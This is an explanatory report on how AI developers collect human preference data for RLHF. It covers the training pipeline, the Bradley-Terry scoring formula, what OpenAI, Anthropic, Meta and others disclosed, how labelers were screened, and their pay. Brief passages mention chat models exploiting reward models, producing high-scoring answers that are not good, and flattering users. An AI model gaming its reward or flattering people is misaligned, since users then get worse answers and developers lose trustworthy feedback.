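# Unpublished know-how in collecting human preference data for chat models

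## What is preference data, and what was there to know about collecting it?

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2-Chat use these records to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant whose answers people find useful. The judgments come from labelers, whom the developer or its vendor pays to compare, rate or write answers. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out an influential version of it for video games and simulated robots. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers, with equations, applying it to large language models. Much less was public about how to get good comparisons.

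Three projects come up often in the public record. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions with the help of about 40 contractors. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an assistant on the choices of online workers who talked with it. At Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained a chat model on more than a million comparisons and released it publicly.

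### One prompt through the pipeline

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 and InstructGPT were asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, about two children and a young man, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

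The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this. The model now answers questions, but some of its answers are much better than others, so the developer next collects comparisons between answers.

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The fine-tuned model answers it more than once, and the answers differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. One answer explains that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Another attributes the color to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A labeler reads both and picks the first. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer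 and the rejected answer, which together make up one piece of preference data.

The three projects each asked for this judgment differently. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which saves reading time because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them as if they were independent, the model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. Anthropic's workers saw two answers at every turn of a conversation, which continued from the one they chose. Meta's labelers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was on a four-level scale from significantly better to negligibly better or unsure.

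Next the developer trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is normally a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. The number is the model's score for an answer to a given prompt, and training adjusts the network to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones.

In the last step, the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers take no part in this step, and the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for it had no human judgments attached. People judge a limited number of answers, and the reward model then scores as many more as the developer can afford to generate. Having a person score everything would have been too expensive for Christiano and colleagues, whose system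 needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

The reward model is an imperfect substitute, and optimizing hard against it can produce answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the chat model moved away from its fine-tuned starting point. For several rounds, Touvron and colleagues used a simpler procedure in which they sampled many answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned the model on it. Developers then often repeat the process with comparisons between the new model's answers, because a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

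### From scores to a predicted choice

The link between scores and human choices is one short formula. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the scattering answer scores 1.5 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labelers will pick the scattering answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

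The formula comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert derives it by giving each item a positive strength and setting its chance of winning to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the item's score turns this into the sigmoid of the difference in scores. Chess's Elo ratings are closely related, with the difference in two players' points predicting who wins. Bai and colleagues equate one point of score with about 174 Elo points.

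| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted share choosing A | Same gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 348 |
| 3 | 95% | 522 |

Training works backward from labelers' choices to the scores. For every comparison, the developer computes a loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), and adjusts the network to reduce it. When the gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B. The unexpected choice, B, also pulls harder on the scores, narrowing the gap with a force of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for A in the other direction. If 73 of 100 labelers pick A and 27 pick B, the pulls cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1.

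So a score gap measures how consistently labelers chose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. Careless labeling also affects the scores. If attentive labelers would choose answer A 95% of the time, the gap is about 3. If a fifth of the choices are instead random, A wins only about 86% of the time, and the gap that fits the data shrinks to about 1.8. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this in their model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

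Bai and colleagues tested their reward models' predictions on comparisons they had kept out of training. A model trained only on helpfulness judgments was very well calibrated. When it predicted a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, they chose it about that often. A model also trained on harm judgments was slightly underconfident. These results are reassuring for answers similar to those the labelers saw, but the same paper reports significant failures once training pushed the chat model toward much higher scores.

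The formula also cannot express circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all of those choices. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that a single number has to reflect accuracy, tone, length and taste, along with the labeler's culture and the design of the screen they used. He regards the formula as a useful approximation that worked early and stayed in use.

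All three projects used the equation and none kept it secret, but they disagreed about what data to put into it. Touvron and colleagues used their four levels of preference to force larger score gaps between clearly unequal answers, and reported better accuracy on such pairs. Lambert notes that Meta dropped this refinement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Bai and colleagues also recorded how strongly workers preferred an answer, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences. A newcomer who knew the equation would still have had to decide whether asking about preference strength was worth a labeler's time.

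### Why compare answers instead of writing them

Supervised fine-tuning treats a labeler's text as the correct answer and trains the model to reproduce it word by word. It gives the model no information about what a bad answer looks like. A comparison gives much less information per item, only that a labeler preferred one answer to another, but it does identify a worse answer. The reward model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong, if the labeler picks the less wrong one.

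The basic argument for collecting comparisons is that people can recognize good work they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human judgments on short video clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could easily demonstrate with the robot's joints. They also found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to text by having people choose between summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI's InstructGPT team followed its procedure.

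Meta's researchers came to the same view, though many of them had at first preferred written answers, which give a denser training signal. Touvron and colleagues argue that the quality of labelers' writing varies widely, that a model trained on their answers copies the poor ones along with the good, and that the best writer on the team limits how well the model can write. They suggest that labelers vary less when they only have to choose between answers. After a manual review of 180 cases found the model's answers often competitive with the human ones, they stopped at 27,540 written examples and shifted their budget to comparisons, collecting 1,418,091 of them.

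The review covered only 180 cases, and the argument about uneven writers was proposed after the fact. No one tested it by spending equal money on writing and on comparing. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to such a test. Their labelers preferred the model trained on comparisons to the one that had only imitated written answers, but the comparison-trained model had also been trained on tens of thousands of additional prompts. Their result does support the claim that comparisons add something on top of demonstrations. Anthropic's experience also suggests that comparisons are useful. Its team skipped training the model to imitate labelers' written answers, and crowdworkers still preferred the finished assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading that as a measure of performance on real tasks.

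Judging answers is easier than writing them, but judges can make mistakes that careful writers would not. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, because few workers checked the links. The reward model learns this preference just as it learns any other.

### What outsiders were missing, and three meanings of know-how

By 2023, then, a competent engineer could read how to train a reward model and how to optimize against it. Touvron and colleagues nevertheless complained that the stage of fine-tuning to human preferences in commercial products was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, ranks the collection of this data among the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected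 it. The missing detail concerned five matters:

1. Labelers: whom to hire, and how to recognize a good one.
2. Guidelines: what the written instructions should count as a better answer, especially when helpfulness and safety conflict.
3. Checking: how to tell whether the choices are any good when two reasonable people may disagree.
4. Prompts: which requests the labelers should see answers to, and where to get them.
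5. Repeated collection: how often to gather new comparisons as the model changes, and what to alter between one batch and the next.

People tend to call all of this know-how, and the word covers at least three different things.

Some of this know-how consists of withheld facts that one document could reveal. Labeling guidelines are the clearest case. According to Lambert, outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI released its InstructGPT guidelines and later deleted the file, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it online. Anyone can read that file to learn what OpenAI told its labelers, without training or a budget.

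Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing the work and have trouble passing on in writing. Lambert's account of buying comparisons from a vendor illustrates it. A typical contract delivers data weekly for about six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the early weeks working out what they want, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early data than of the later data. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team that has never done this may still be collecting comparisons between answers from a model it does not trust in the last week. Even a newcomer who has read Lambert's schedule may well have a bad first contract.

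Collecting preference data also takes resources, such as money and users. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000 and says that vendors favor customers with large budgets or well-known names. OpenAI drew most of its InstructGPT prompts from customers already typing requests into its website. A rival could easily learn this, but that wouldn't give it the money or users to act on it.

A single matter can involve facts, resources and experience. Ouyang and colleagues published the mix of requests behind InstructGPT's reward model: 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions and only 8.4% were chat. The mix is a fact that anyone can now look up. The customers who supplied the requests were a resource, and judging whether the same mix would suit another product takes experience.

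Outsiders catch up differently on each kind of know-how. They can learn a withheld fact at once from a leak or a published appendix. They gain tacit knowledge by hiring experienced staff or by going through a few failed rounds, and they can overcome a shortage of money or users only by finding more. The sections below sort the evidence on the five matters by these kinds. The sorting is difficult because an outsider who failed usually lacked several of these things at once, so a failure seldom shows which one mattered. Documents also leak more easily than skills do, which probably makes withheld facts look like a larger share of the know-how than they were.

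## What have developers disclosed, and what have they kept back?

Most of what outsiders know about collecting preference data comes from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published in 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis (2025) reached this view in *Decoding Alignment* after reading the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The same companies have since released far stronger models and written far less about how they collect comparisons.

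### The record from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in a web post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 27, 2022). The paper that followed had long appendices that touched on all five matters, with the most detail on labelers and prompts. On repeated collection, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that most comparisons involved answers from models trained to imitate demonstrations, and some involved answers from models already trained with RLHF.

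In Anthropic's April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues explained where they found their workers and showed screenshots of the instructions. They said they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also published about 160,000 of the comparisons, which no other developer in Chalkidis's audit has done for a chat model.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a web announcement and no paper. It said that the method was InstructGPT's with small changes to data collection, and that trainers ranked alternative answers to messages from their own chats with the model. It did not say how many trainers there were or what it had told them. In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave test results, but it declined to describe how it had built the training data. Chalkidis could find two facts about preference comparisons in the report. OpenAI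 had collected more of them, and it had added model-generated ones to discourage answers that invent details missing from a text the user supplied.

Meta partly reversed the trend in July 2023. Touvron and colleagues described the form labelers filled in and reported on each of their 14 batches of data, which is still one of the fullest public accounts of repeated collection. They did not say how many labelers they used or who the labelers were. The people who wrote answers seem to have been tested on grammar, reading and judgment, but it is unclear whether those who compared answers took the same tests. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 report disclosed that labelers could also edit the better answer, which produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers.

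By 2025 the document developers usually published with a model was a system card, which dealt mostly with tests and risks. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic states briefly that outside platforms manage its data workers. It had made a similar statement for Claude 3, listing the tasks as choosing between outputs, rating them and probing the model for weaknesses. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card that it had trained the model to flatter users less and to follow company safety policies, but did not explain what part human comparisons played. According to Lambert, outsiders still did not know in 2026 what share of the comparisons behind the latest models came from people rather than AI feedback.

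| Document | Labelers | Guidelines | Checking | Prompts | Repeated collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Hiring, screening, survey | Excerpts and a link to a full text | Agreement rates | Sources and mix of uses | A sentence or two |
| Anthropic paper, 2022 | Hiring, survey | Screenshots | Workers not filtered by agreement | Written by workers | Several rounds |
| ChatGPT post, 2022 | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Trainers' own chats | Nothing |
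| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Llama 2 paper, 2023 | Tests for answer writers | Summary | Review of written answers | Written by labelers | 14 batches |
| Llama 3 report, 2024 | Nothing new | Little | Near-identical answers removed | Little | Brief |
| Claude 4 card, 2025 | Tasks, unnamed platforms | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
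| GPT-5 card, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### What Chalkidis's audit found

Chalkidis put ten questions to each model family's documents:

1. Which objectives did the developer choose?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which objective wins when two conflict?
4. What does a labeler actually do with the answers?
5. How does the developer hire, select and prepare labelers?
6. How does it select prompts?
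7. Does it filter the finished comparisons?
8. How many did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

Using his own judgment, he then graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for an account that would meet the standards of open science.

Developers were clearest about what labelers do. All of them had people compare or rank two or more answers to a prompt, and most said so plainly. Newcomers needed this detail least, since anyone could copy the format from a screenshot. Developers wrote much less about how they selected and trained labelers, picked prompts or filtered the results. On filtering, Chalkidis found scattered remarks about removing duplicates, dropping ties and weak preferences, and reviewing work by hand, though the manual review covered written answers, not comparisons.

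Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta earned high grades for disclosure, and only for their early papers. Google and Alibaba were never comparably open. In its first Gemini report, Google wrote that human raters gave relative preferences and that "certain" data projects had considered diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity. It did not specify whether those projects included collecting comparisons. For Gemini 1.5, it described its prompts as "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases" but did not disclose the number of comparisons. For Gemma, its open-weight family, it wrote little more than that it had collected pairs of preferences from human raters.

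Alibaba was unusually specific about prompts. For Qwen 2, its team used a program to tag requests by topic and type, selected them for variety, richness, difficulty and clear intent, and then made some of them harder with an automated method. Chalkidis could not tell whether the resulting prompts went to labelers for comparison or were used only in other training stages. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba published six labeling criteria, with a short paragraph on each: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and avoidance of bias. It gave no information about the labelers who applied them.

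None of the audit's ten questions covers how often labelers agreed or how often the developer gathered fresh comparisons, so a company could have scored full marks without disclosing either. Chalkidis left out Mistral, a French developer, because its documents hardly discuss the subject. He also left out the open project OLMo, whose inclusion might have raised the average.

He also misread one table, reporting that OpenAI's customers gave preferences on about 41,000 prompts and wondering how they could have judged answers without guidelines or training. The customers only wrote the prompts, and OpenAI's paid labelers ranked the answers. The error doesn't change the overall pattern, but it shows how easily a careful reader can misunderstand a procedure described only in an appendix table.

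A practice's absence from a system card is also weak evidence that the company doesn't use it. Anthropic's statement that workers choose between outputs shows that the company was still paying for human judgments in 2025, long after it had stopped describing them in any detail.

### The guidelines that OpenAI published and deleted

The InstructGPT guidelines are the one case where a large developer released its full written instructions to labelers and later withdrew them. The conference version of the paper left them out. In the checklist required by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, Ouyang and colleagues explained that the instructions were "very long" and pointed to excerpts in the appendix. But on the project's GitHub page, OpenAI linked to the complete text as a public Google document, along with separate instructions for judging toxic language.

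In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives no date or reason for the deletion of the file, which he recovered. He also adapted part of it in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) for labelers who rated pairs of chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 8.

OpenAI described the recovered document as the instructions for its final evaluations, in which labelers graded finished models. It had told labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting the training data, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rival who used the document as a guide to collecting training data would therefore have reversed the priority used to train InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper mentions this change only in an appendix.

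### Does any open model come with its human preference data?

Lambert writes in his textbook that no open model has been released with both its human preference data and the method used to collect them, though in his lecture he says that "very few" have. Each known release is incomplete. Anthropic published its comparisons and a long paper on how it gathered them, but not the model. Meta released Llama 2 and described its collection, but kept the comparisons. OpenAI published about 179,000 comparisons of summaries and 17,000 of long answers to questions. These came from projects that preceded InstructGPT, not from a general chat model. Researchers have also made comparisons from millions of votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which were cast by users whom no developer had selected or instructed.

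Lambert names the chip maker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which helped train its open Nemotron models, as the nearest thing to an exception. They seem to count as one of the "very few" in his lecture, but they fall short by the wording of his book. OpenAssistant, a 2023 volunteer project, is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim, since it released its contributors' rankings, the guidelines they followed and models trained on the data. The claim holds up much better for the models that most people use. Chalkidis also points out that nobody outside the large developers can tell how closely HelpSteer and similar datasets resemble the data those developers use.

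### Why developers went quiet

Developers have given few reasons for withholding information. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding a list of items that included model size, hardware, data and training method, but did not say which reason covered the data. The only other explanation from a developer in these documents is the InstructGPT team's remark about length. On the same checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered no when asked whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their results, and gave no reason. They also answered no on wages, and mentioned a survey of labeler satisfaction instead.

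Observers have suggested other reasons for withholding preference data, and Meta's behavior is the strongest evidence that competition is one of them. While Touvron and colleagues waited for their own data, they started training their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. They then kept their own 1.4 million comparisons private. A company that releases such data can expect rivals to use it the same way. Anthropic released its comparisons about a year before it sold a chat model, so competitive pressure was probably weaker while the product was still a research project.

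Chalkidis thinks secrecy plays a part but gives more weight to three other causes: companies now write mainly about reasoning, images and software agents; they may have nothing new to report about human feedback; and they increasingly train on text and judgments produced by models. The use of model-produced data explains some of the silence, since Meta said that most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models. Having nothing new to report is a less convincing explanation, because a company could still state in one sentence how many people it employed and how it chose them, as OpenAI did in 2022.

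Contracts are a better-documented obstacle, at least for the data itself. In *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert describes buying human data that he intended to publish while he worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Legal discussions slowed several of those releases and stopped some. Vendors sell data, so they had little reason to let a customer give it away. Lambert adds that the fine print of the default terms often forbids publication. Such terms can explain why a buyer keeps its comparisons private, but they don't so easily explain why it won't publish guidelines that it wrote itself, unless the vendor's confidentiality terms cover those too.

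The evidence that legal worries kept developers from disclosing data is weaker. Lambert claims in Interconnects that the Llama 2 team wanted to reveal its training data "but the lawyers said otherwise". He did not work at Meta, and he doesn't say whether he means the preference comparisons or the much larger text dataset used to train the base model, where copyright is an obvious concern.

Privacy was probably one reason OpenAI did not publish its prompts, which came largely from customers. A notice had told those customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed, but that was not consent to publish it, and removing names and addresses would not have hidden a customer's unreleased product. Anthropic did not face this problem because its paid workers made up their own requests. Meta's labelers also wrote their own prompts, but Meta published none of them.

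Since 2023, journalists have reported that labelers in poorer countries do this work for large AI companies. Chalkidis found no acknowledgment of this in the documents he read. He presents the workers' invisibility as a result of non-disclosure, and offers no evidence that companies kept quiet in order to hide them.

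## Who are the labelers, and how are they chosen?

The fullest public account of how a developer chose its labelers is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI found about 40 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data vendor Scale AI. Customers' requests covered many more kinds of task than earlier projects on summarization, and some touched on controversial subjects, so OpenAI looked for people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at noticing potentially harmful text.

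### OpenAI's screening test

The researchers judged each candidate on four criteria:

1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers collected prompts and answers, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. They marked the sensitive ones themselves and measured how often the candidate agreed.
2. Ranking answers. The candidate ranked several model answers to real customer prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the result with their own rankings.
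3. Writing. The candidate answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Knowledge of groups and topics. The candidate named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive content about many groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. So it asked candidates which cultural groups they knew about. The answers could not be scored as right or wrong, and the other three criteria had soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers made the final choice by judgment, working from anonymized results.

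The 75% bar was fairly demanding. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so candidates had to match the researchers roughly as often as researchers matched each other, though on a different task. OpenAI was also selecting people who shared its taste. Ouyang and colleagues concede that they were training the model toward their own preferences as well as the labelers', because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

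OpenAI kept its InstructGPT labeling team small on purpose, because close communication was easier with a few contractors who worked full time. The paper thanks nearly 40 labelers by name. A rival could copy the four selection criteria from the appendix, but it would still need researchers willing to label the test material, grade applicants' writing, decide which borderline candidates to keep, and answer labelers' questions throughout the project.

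### The 19 who answered the survey

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The published nationality percentages work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. That makes 18, so one respondent seems to have skipped the question. OpenAI summarized this as mostly the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Without it, the two places account for seven of the 18.

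Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35, and none were 65 or older. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's, and two had stopped at high school. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, though OpenAI did not publish the rate. Six found the task repetitive.

About half the team did not answer the survey, and people who disliked the job had less reason to. Even so, the answers don't fit the common view of labeling as work for people without qualifications.

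### Did the screening matter?

A model trained on the preferences of 40 people might not suit anyone else. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced none of the training data.

The unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and the screened labelers 72.6% (±1.5). The two groups also ranked the models similarly. The researchers measured how often labelers preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model, a large GPT-3 trained only to imitate written answers. In both groups, every version of InstructGPT did far better than plain GPT-3 on this measure.

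Another experiment tested whether a reward model trained on some labelers' choices could predict other labelers' choices. The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labelers who were not in their training data, compared with 72.4% for labelers who were. Chance is 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance when predicting the choices of new labelers.

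The labelers who skipped the screening agreed more often, but that doesn't show the screening was wasted effort, because the comparison between models was easy. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and with a gap that wide, careless and careful labelers will usually put the models in the same order.

The screening also dealt mostly with sensitive content, and OpenAI's contractors marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. If the screening had raised agreement on those prompts by 20 points, overall agreement would have risen by about 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. So the screening could have helped on the prompts OpenAI worried about without detectably changing overall agreement.

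The two groups also may not have done equally hard work. The screened labelers produced the training data and the unscreened ones did not, so the two agreement rates may have been measured on different comparisons. Agreement within a group is an imperfect sign of good judgment, since people can share a bad habit.

The five-group experiment provides little evidence for or against screening, because it only involved the labelers who had supplied training data. It does suggest that 40 labelers were enough to capture preferences shared across the team.

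Training one reward model on unscreened labelers' choices and another on screened labelers' choices, then comparing the resulting chat models, would show whether screening matters. The InstructGPT team did not run this experiment. For ordinary requests, a newcomer who hired through the same vendors and skipped the screening test would probably have got usable comparisons. People outside OpenAI have little evidence about whether the same is true for requests about race, sex or politics.

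### Anthropic's prolific twenty and Meta's four exams

Anthropic put much less effort into selection. Bai and colleagues started on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and invited workers in the United States who held its "master" qualification, which Amazon awards for a good record on the site. They also tried the general and international pools and found the work considerably worse, though they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study.

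Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the team did not evaluate everyone. It read those people's conversations and kept the workers whose dialogues were the most sophisticated and varied. It also banned a small number of others for very poor work. The team guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of answers. Reading dialogues was simpler than checking workers' choices between answers, and the team hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, carefully filtered one.

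Anthropic hired another group on Upwork with similarly light vetting. It found that paying by the hour, which is easy on Upwork, encouraged better conversations, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied most of the data. The selected Mechanical Turk workers joined a Slack channel where they could report problems. When they pointed out that one type of model was slow to reply, Anthropic raised the pay for talking to it.

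Anthropic's team only measured afterwards how often its researchers and workers made the same choice. They agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. That average is well below OpenAI's 75% cutoff, although the two companies measured agreement on different tasks. Anthropic still trained a successful assistant on the data.

Meta went the other way. Touvron and colleagues describe four tests:

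1. A timed 50-minute exam on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates had to score 90% on the first part before they could attempt the others, and then average 4 on those.
2. A set of 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, with two pieces of writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
3. A set of 31 questions in which candidates graded answers and ranked alternatives. Meta's own team had answered the same questions, and a candidate passed by agreeing on more than 26.
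4. A writing assignment. Candidates chose at least six of 18 prompts and answered them, and Meta's staff checked whether the results were good enough for production. The pass mark was an average above 4.

The ranking questions are some evidence that the people who compared answers took these tests too.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | Meta, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labelers | Upwork, Scale AI | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Unknown |
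| Number | About 40 | About 20 produced most of the data | Unknown |
| Tests before the work began | Flagging, ranking, writing, self-report | None beyond Amazon's qualification | Four exams |
| Required agreement with company staff | 75%, flexible | None | At least 27 of 31 questions |

All three companies ended up with chat models that people liked, so no single one of these procedures can have been essential. Selection may still have made a difference, because the models, budgets and amounts of data all differed, and Meta's 1.4 million comparisons could have made up for many bad choices. Anthropic's experience is the most useful to a newcomer with little money, because it shows that a company can start with almost no testing and choose its long-term workers from the people who turn up and do the most work.

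### Experts, and projects with thousands of contractors

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI generally told their labelers to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, though some labelers used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Anthropic did not expect its workers to do much fact-checking. Both companies could accept this while their models made mistakes that any attentive reader would notice. It becomes a problem when a model gives two fluent answers to a question about tax law or organic chemistry and only a specialist can tell which is wrong.

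Vendors have adopted the word "expert" for the people they hire. Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI, calls them "experts" and says it hires them for their expertise and judgment (statement to Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). In the statement, Mercor describes what it forbids its contractors to do, but not how it tests applicants.

The best-documented recent project doesn't look much like expert work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts to reveal that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors, who each summarize what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rate them from one to seven. They look for flattery, excessive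 emojis, patronizing language and claims to human experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, which suggests that other teams check the facts.

One reviewer, who lives in North America, called the work "very rote" and earns more than $50 an hour for it. Mercor organizes the work through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the investigation. So at least one project does pay the higher rate, but that pay seems to be for fluent English and good taste more than for knowledge of a subject. OpenAI may well employ chemists and lawyers on other projects, but there is little public evidence about how it finds and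 pays them.

OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, which is some 250 times the size of the InstructGPT team. Researchers cannot answer everybody's questions at that size. Contractors ask one another for advice in Slack channels, and other contractors review their work. The Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. OpenAI's instructions also changed during the InstructGPT project, but those labelers could ask the people who had written them.

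In a large remote workforce, some workers may also use AI to do their work, a problem the 2022 papers never mention. Three contractors told Cox that reviewers may not use AI, and one said that a worker caught using it is usually dismissed at once. The ban covers Grammarly and AI translation, so a worker would probably now be dismissed for using the translation services that some InstructGPT labelers relied on. One contractor who admitted using AI provided what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work.

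Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sabotaging the work by sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. One anonymous account isn't enough to establish how common this is. Deliberate reversals do twice as much harm as random choices, because reversing 10% of choices has the same effect on the win rates as making 20% of them at random.

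### Pay and conditions below the top tier

Most data workers who have described their pay earn far less than $50 an hour. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

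Some of them also earn less than the hourly figure, because the work comes in bursts. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% waited more than eight hours. Only 30% said their employer paid them for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid earns about $11.75 an hour.

Most respondents (87%) also said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those working to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union argues that these conditions produce worse AI systems. That is plausible, since a rushed labeler with little training is more likely to pick the longer or more confident answer, but the survey measured workers' experiences, not the quality of their labels. It also covered data work in general, including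 rating results for Google's search products, and the union is not a neutral surveyor because it is campaigning for better conditions.

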